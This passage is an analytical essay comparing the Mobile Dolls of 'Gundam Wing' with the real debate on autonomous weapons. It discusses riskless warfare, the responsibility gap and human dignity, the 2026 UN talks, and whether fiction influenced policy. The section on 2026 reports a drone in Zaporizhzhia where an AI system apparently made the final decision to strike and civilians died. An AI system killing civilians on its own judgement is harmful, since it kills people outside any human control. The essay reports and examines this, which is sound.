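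Dekim still has dolls. When agents of the Preventers, a small government security force, scan an approaching group of Tauruses, their heat detector shows nothing aboard. They conclude that most of the machines are dolls and that the main force must be elsewhere. That force takes Brussels in new piloted suits called Serpents. The film doesn't explain why Dekim uses pilots there. The Gundam pilots risk their own lives to disable the Serpents without killing anyone, and when Dekim tries to shoot Relena, one of his own soldiers saves her by killing him. If Dekim's army had been made up of dolls, the Gundam pilots would have had no reason to hold back, and none of his troops would have turned on him. The risk of such disloyalty is a reason for a ruler to want dolls.

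Wufei joins the rebels partly because he rejects how Relena makes peace, which he describes as throwing away weapons and "confining soldiers". He tells Heero that he is fighting for people who were used as weapons. Relena has moved away from strict doctrine by then. When she urges the public to stand up to Mariemaia, her captors ask whether she is breaking with total pacifism. She replies that the world needs people who hope for peace, "and not a principle or an assertion", and the crowds that answer her appeal come unarmed.

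*Battlefield of Pacifists*, a two-chapter manga from 1997, is set a few months before the film, while disarmament is still under way. Katsuhiko Chiba wrote it and Kōichi Tokita drew it. *Go Forth, Gundam Team* (Seow, 2025) credits Chiba with the script of episode 44. According to MechaBay's *New Mobile Report Gundam Wing*, rumours spread about Vulkanus, an OZ factory lost in space with many Mobile Dolls inside. The Perfect Peace People, a movement that demands even stricter disarmament than Relena does, turns out to want the factory for itself and has already designed a new model of Virgo.

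When a government disarms human soldiers by sending them home, anyone who wants the army back has to persuade them to return, but whoever finds the dolls in the Vulkanus factory can use them. The more thoroughly everyone else disarms, the fewer dolls it takes to win, which would explain why a group that wanted the factory campaigned for stricter disarmament. The five pilots find Vulkanus and destroy it with their Gundams.

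## The series compared with the real debate on autonomous weapons

*Gundam Wing* finished its run in Japan in March 1996, seventeen years before anyone organised an international campaign against autonomous weapons. Eleven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 (Bernhard Seidl's chapter on Japan in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis, 2025). *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (Fortune, 2013) describes activists outside the British Parliament that April with a life-size talking robot. United Nations talks began in Geneva in May 2014, and delegates from 87 countries spoke (Good Authority, *The Skynet factor*).

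The series was an early treatment of autonomous weapons, but both the weapons and stories about them already existed. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) dates the earliest autonomous weapons to the 1970s. The classic killer-robot stories named in the University at Buffalo's *Researchers question if banning of 'killer robots' actually will stop robots* (2016) are also older than the series. They include *Star Trek*'s "The Doomsday Machine" (1967) and *The Terminator* (1984). Within the franchise, the film *Gundam F91* (1991) already had unmanned machines that hunt people through a colony.

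### Riskless warfare

The legal scholar Paul Kahn comes closest to Treize in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Riskless warfare means that one side can kill without risking its own people's lives. Kahn notes that most soldiers in ordinary wars have done nothing to deserve death, and many had no choice about serving. He argues that their enemies may still kill them because soldiers on each side threaten the other and may defend themselves. If one side is no longer in danger, it loses that justification. Its operations start to look like policing, and police may use force only against people who are guilty or dangerous. The paradox is that an army has every reason to protect its soldiers, but if it does so completely, it undermines its right to kill enemy soldiers.

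The Virgos' easy win over Treize's supporters in episode 26 fits Kahn's argument well. The Virgos have no pilots, so nobody on Romefeller's side would die even if a shot got through the shields. Treize objects that such a victory is worth nothing to the winner. By Kahn's argument, the losing pilots can object too, because Romefeller is killing people who can't threaten anyone on its side.

Dermail might accept the comparison with policing, since he wants the dolls to keep order in every country. But the dolls would then have to tell the guilty from the innocent, and the Tauruses can't even tell one Leo from another. Kahn also expects a weaker side that can't reach enemy soldiers to attack enemy civilians instead, a worry the scene leaves out. Treize's supporters keep fighting the dolls.

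I don't think self-defence can carry all the weight Kahn puts on it.

Soldiers may also kill to protect other people, and a remote operator in no danger can save a town by stopping an advancing column.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser gives the strongest answer to Treize in *Moral Predators* (2010), a defence of remotely piloted aircraft. Strawser argues that a commander who orders someone to do something worthwhile must not expose that person to lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the goal. Armies already follow this rule when they send a robot to defuse a bomb. OZ follows it in episode 17, when it uses dolls to clear a field of space mines. It would be hard to defend a commander who sent pilots instead because the danger would give the job more worth. Treize can explain why combat is different only by making the risk part of the goal, which is the premise that people outside his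 circle have least reason to accept.

This doesn't vindicate Romefeller. Strawser's duty applies to soldiers who are fighting justly, and it lapses if the safer weapon is worse at sparing people who aren't legitimate targets. He is also defending aircraft with a human operator. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser argue that autonomous weapons are objectionable because even one that made no mistakes couldn't act for reasons, and so couldn't kill for moral reasons. That is close to what Treize seems to mean by "soulless", but their objection doesn't require anyone to be in danger.

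In a newspaper interview that Seidl quotes, the Japanese astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi dismisses talk of weapons that save soldiers' lives as "black humour" and calls for a path of no armaments. Relena takes the same position in the series.

### Starting a war

Many critics of autonomous weapons fear that leaders will go to war more readily when their own soldiers are safe, a fear that fans also attribute to Treize. Human Rights Watch made this argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012), and Seidl finds the same fear in Japanese newspapers.

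The argument that autonomous weapons make war more likely by reducing the risk to a side's own soldiers also applies to body armour and better field hospitals, which hardly anyone wants to abolish. Its defenders need to show that removing nearly all the risk changes leaders' behaviour in a way that reducing it does not. Lower risk could also make it easier to send help to people facing a massacre.

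*Gundam Wing* illustrates this argument poorly. OZ seizes power ten episodes before the first doll appears, and Dermail answers to a council of nobles rather than to voters whose children might die. The series better illustrates a related danger, that waging war takes fewer willing people, as White Fang's capture of the doll factory shows. The fear that autonomous weapons will spread to terrorists and authoritarian regimes is the nearest equivalent in the newspapers Seidl studied.

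### The responsibility gap

The responsibility gap is the claim that no one can fairly be held responsible for a killing that an autonomous weapon decided on. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the argument famous in 2007. In Robillard's account (*Does Terminator Have Rights?*, 2025), the argument starts from the premise that waging war requires someone who can justly answer for the enemy soldiers it kills. Neither the programmer nor the commanding officer can justly answer for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes, and the weapon can't because it isn't the kind of thing that bears responsibility. There are no other plausible candidates, so using such a weapon is wrong and amounts to treating the enemy "like vermin".

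Robillard thinks the responsibility gap doesn't exist. If a weapon really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and it probably has rights or interests too. If it doesn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and used it, as it does when any large organisation causes harm. Robillard believes that no computer program will ever really make decisions, so in practice he holds the people responsible. He also thinks that talk of a gap is harmful because it encourages designers and commanders to believe they are not responsible.

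The weak point is the word "fairly", because Sparrow can agree that people built the weapon and still ask whether it is fair to blame them for something they couldn't foresee. Robillard accepts that nobody is responsible for genuine accidents, and says they aren't unique to autonomous weapons. But if these weapons caused many such accidents, most of the original worry would remain.

Robillard's account fits episode 19 well, when the dolls kill OZ's own soldiers. Someone wrote the dolls' crude rule about types of target, and someone else launched them inside a colony full of OZ suits. A court could call that negligence without any new philosophy. Heero's part complicates the blame, but deceiving an enemy's weapons is an old tactic. The scene also doesn't address Sparrow's main concern, which is what an army owes its enemies, because the victims were on the dolls' own side.

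The Mercurius and Vayeate dolls are a harder case. Because they run on recorded combat data, perhaps no programmer could say in advance what they would do in a fight. White Fang is still clearly responsible for sending them. A responsibility gap would arise only if they did something White Fang had no reason to expect, such as attacking a passing civilian ship.

### Mistaken identity and human dignity

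Campaigners often object both that machines will kill the wrong people and that it is degrading for anyone to be killed by a machine. Better sensors might resolve the first objection, but they would not resolve the second.

Heero's trick in episode 19 matches the first objection. Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers make mistakes too. Seidl quotes a 2021 article in the newspaper *Asahi* that reports their argument that machines could identify the enemy more accurately and kill fewer bystanders because emotion and physical condition don't affect them. In the series, the OZ unit that attacks Trowa, Quatre and Noin by mistake lends some support to that reply.

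The scene in the colony leaves out civilians, who are at the centre of the real debate. An army whose machines mistakenly kill its own soldiers has an obvious reason to fix the machines. It has less reason to hurry when they kill foreign civilians, which is one argument for outside rules.

Stop Killer Robots calls its concern about dignity "digital dehumanisation", which its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* describes as technology reducing human value. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, made the argument more fully in a 2013 report. He argued that a human being should make the decision to kill and take moral responsibility for each life lost, and that machines should not have that power because they have no morality and cannot die.

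Treize would probably agree with Heyns that mortality matters, and his running total of the dead looks like an attempt to take those deaths on himself. But Treize is defending the dignity of the fighter, who he thinks should have to risk something, whereas campaigners mostly speak for the victim and want a person to have at least considered that victim before killing them. If the operator of a remotely piloted suit really chose each target, many campaigners would drop this particular objection, but Treize would still object that the operator was killing without being in danger.

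According to Good Authority, campaigners ask for "meaningful human control" over all targeting decisions. Dorothy's command of White Fang's whole fleet of dolls would probably not meet that standard, even though it puts a human in control.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation in which several experts concluded that an experimental AI system, not a human commander, made the final decision to strike. The strike may be the first reported case in this war of a fully AI-driven weapon killing civilians. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine had tested similar systems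 in Crimea without civilian casualties.

The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded, as an ordinary missile might. Unlike the Tauruses, it apparently didn't mistake the three people for something else. The AI's distinctive role was deciding to attack a petrol station in a city.

The case also shows how hard it can be to hold anyone to account, whether or not Sparrow is right. Ukrainian officials found an Nvidia computer in the debris. Nvidia identified it as a consumer product and said it can't track what it has sold. Somebody in Russia presumably adapted the system and somebody launched the drone, but the Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the attack. The immediate obstacle to accountability is secrecy, which would protect a human bomber crew just as well.

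Four months later, on 16 November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The treaty restricts particularly harmful arms. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed such negotiations. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned states in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

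States at the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed only to keep talking. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The talks fall under a convention that has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, concludes that states serious about one must pursue it elsewhere. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result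 a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty.

Three days after the conference ended, the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the matter to the UN Security Council. Her message, stated in the title of ICRC (2026), was that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control. Disarmament is politically simpler in the series because a single government rules Earth after the war and can ban mobile suits without needing the agreement of a state like Russia.

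### Whether the series influenced the debate

Science fiction does turn up in discussions of autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, reports in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of these references came from journalists and independent bloggers, and far fewer from the campaign's own organisations. She also suggests that people who work on the issue joke about films to ease tension in heated arguments. Neither habit shows that a film changed anyone's policy. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter notes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely test it by observation.

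Surveys offer a little evidence about whether fiction influences people's views. Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan, in the volume edited by Bächle and Bareis, report on 510 people in India who answered an online questionnaire in January 2023. Most knew stories in which AI provides smarter weapons, and most also knew stories in which it overthrows its makers. Fifty-seven per cent said such portrayals had influenced their views on regulation. But when asked how, half said they didn't know and another 15 per cent gave unusable answers. Bode and Mohan draw no firm conclusion about influence.

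In the matching survey of 508 people in Japan, Bode and colleagues found that 51 per cent were unsure whether the stories had affected their views on regulation. Some respondents mentioned anime in general. But the questionnaire asked which of fifteen Western films and series people had seen, so it wasn't designed to detect *Gundam Wing*.

Japanese campaigners have used comics. Peace Boat, an organisation that promotes peace by sailing a passenger ship around the world, published a manga in 2018 whose title Seidl translates as *Manga Introduction: Are the Killer Robots Coming?!* It chose manga because few people in Japan knew about the issue. Another group, the Association for Aid and Relief, produced a booklet for schools with a red-eyed humanoid robot on the cover. These publications show that campaigners thought drawings of machines would hold an audience's attention, but they aren't evidence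 that the campaigners got their ideas from *Gundam Wing*.

Seidl also examined 171 articles on autonomous weapons in three national newspapers. About a third referred to science fiction, most often *The Terminator*, followed by the friendly robots Astro Boy and Doraemon and the writer Isaac Asimov. Some articles contrasted kind Japanese robots with murderous Western ones. Mobile Dolls would be a counterexample, since they are Japanese creations and show no kindness.

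Evidence of influence on officials is easier to find for *The Terminator*. Seidl notes that a Japanese foreign minister, Kōno, used the film to illustrate the risks of AI weapons, and quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who says it comes up in nine out of ten serious conversations on the subject. *Gundam Wing* clearly resembles the later debate, but its influence on that debate is unproven. Showing such influence would require comparable testimony from an officer, diplomat or campaigner.

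Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because writers can reach the same ideas separately. The Indian film *Enthiran* (2010), which many of Bode and Mohan's respondents named, is about a scientist who builds a robot to spare human soldiers from war. A rival rebuilds it with a chip that makes it malicious, and it builds an army of copies of itself. The film shares with *Gundam Wing* both the humane case for replacing soldiers and the danger of someone else taking over the machines, but its writers could easily have arrived at both without drawing on the Mobile Dolls.
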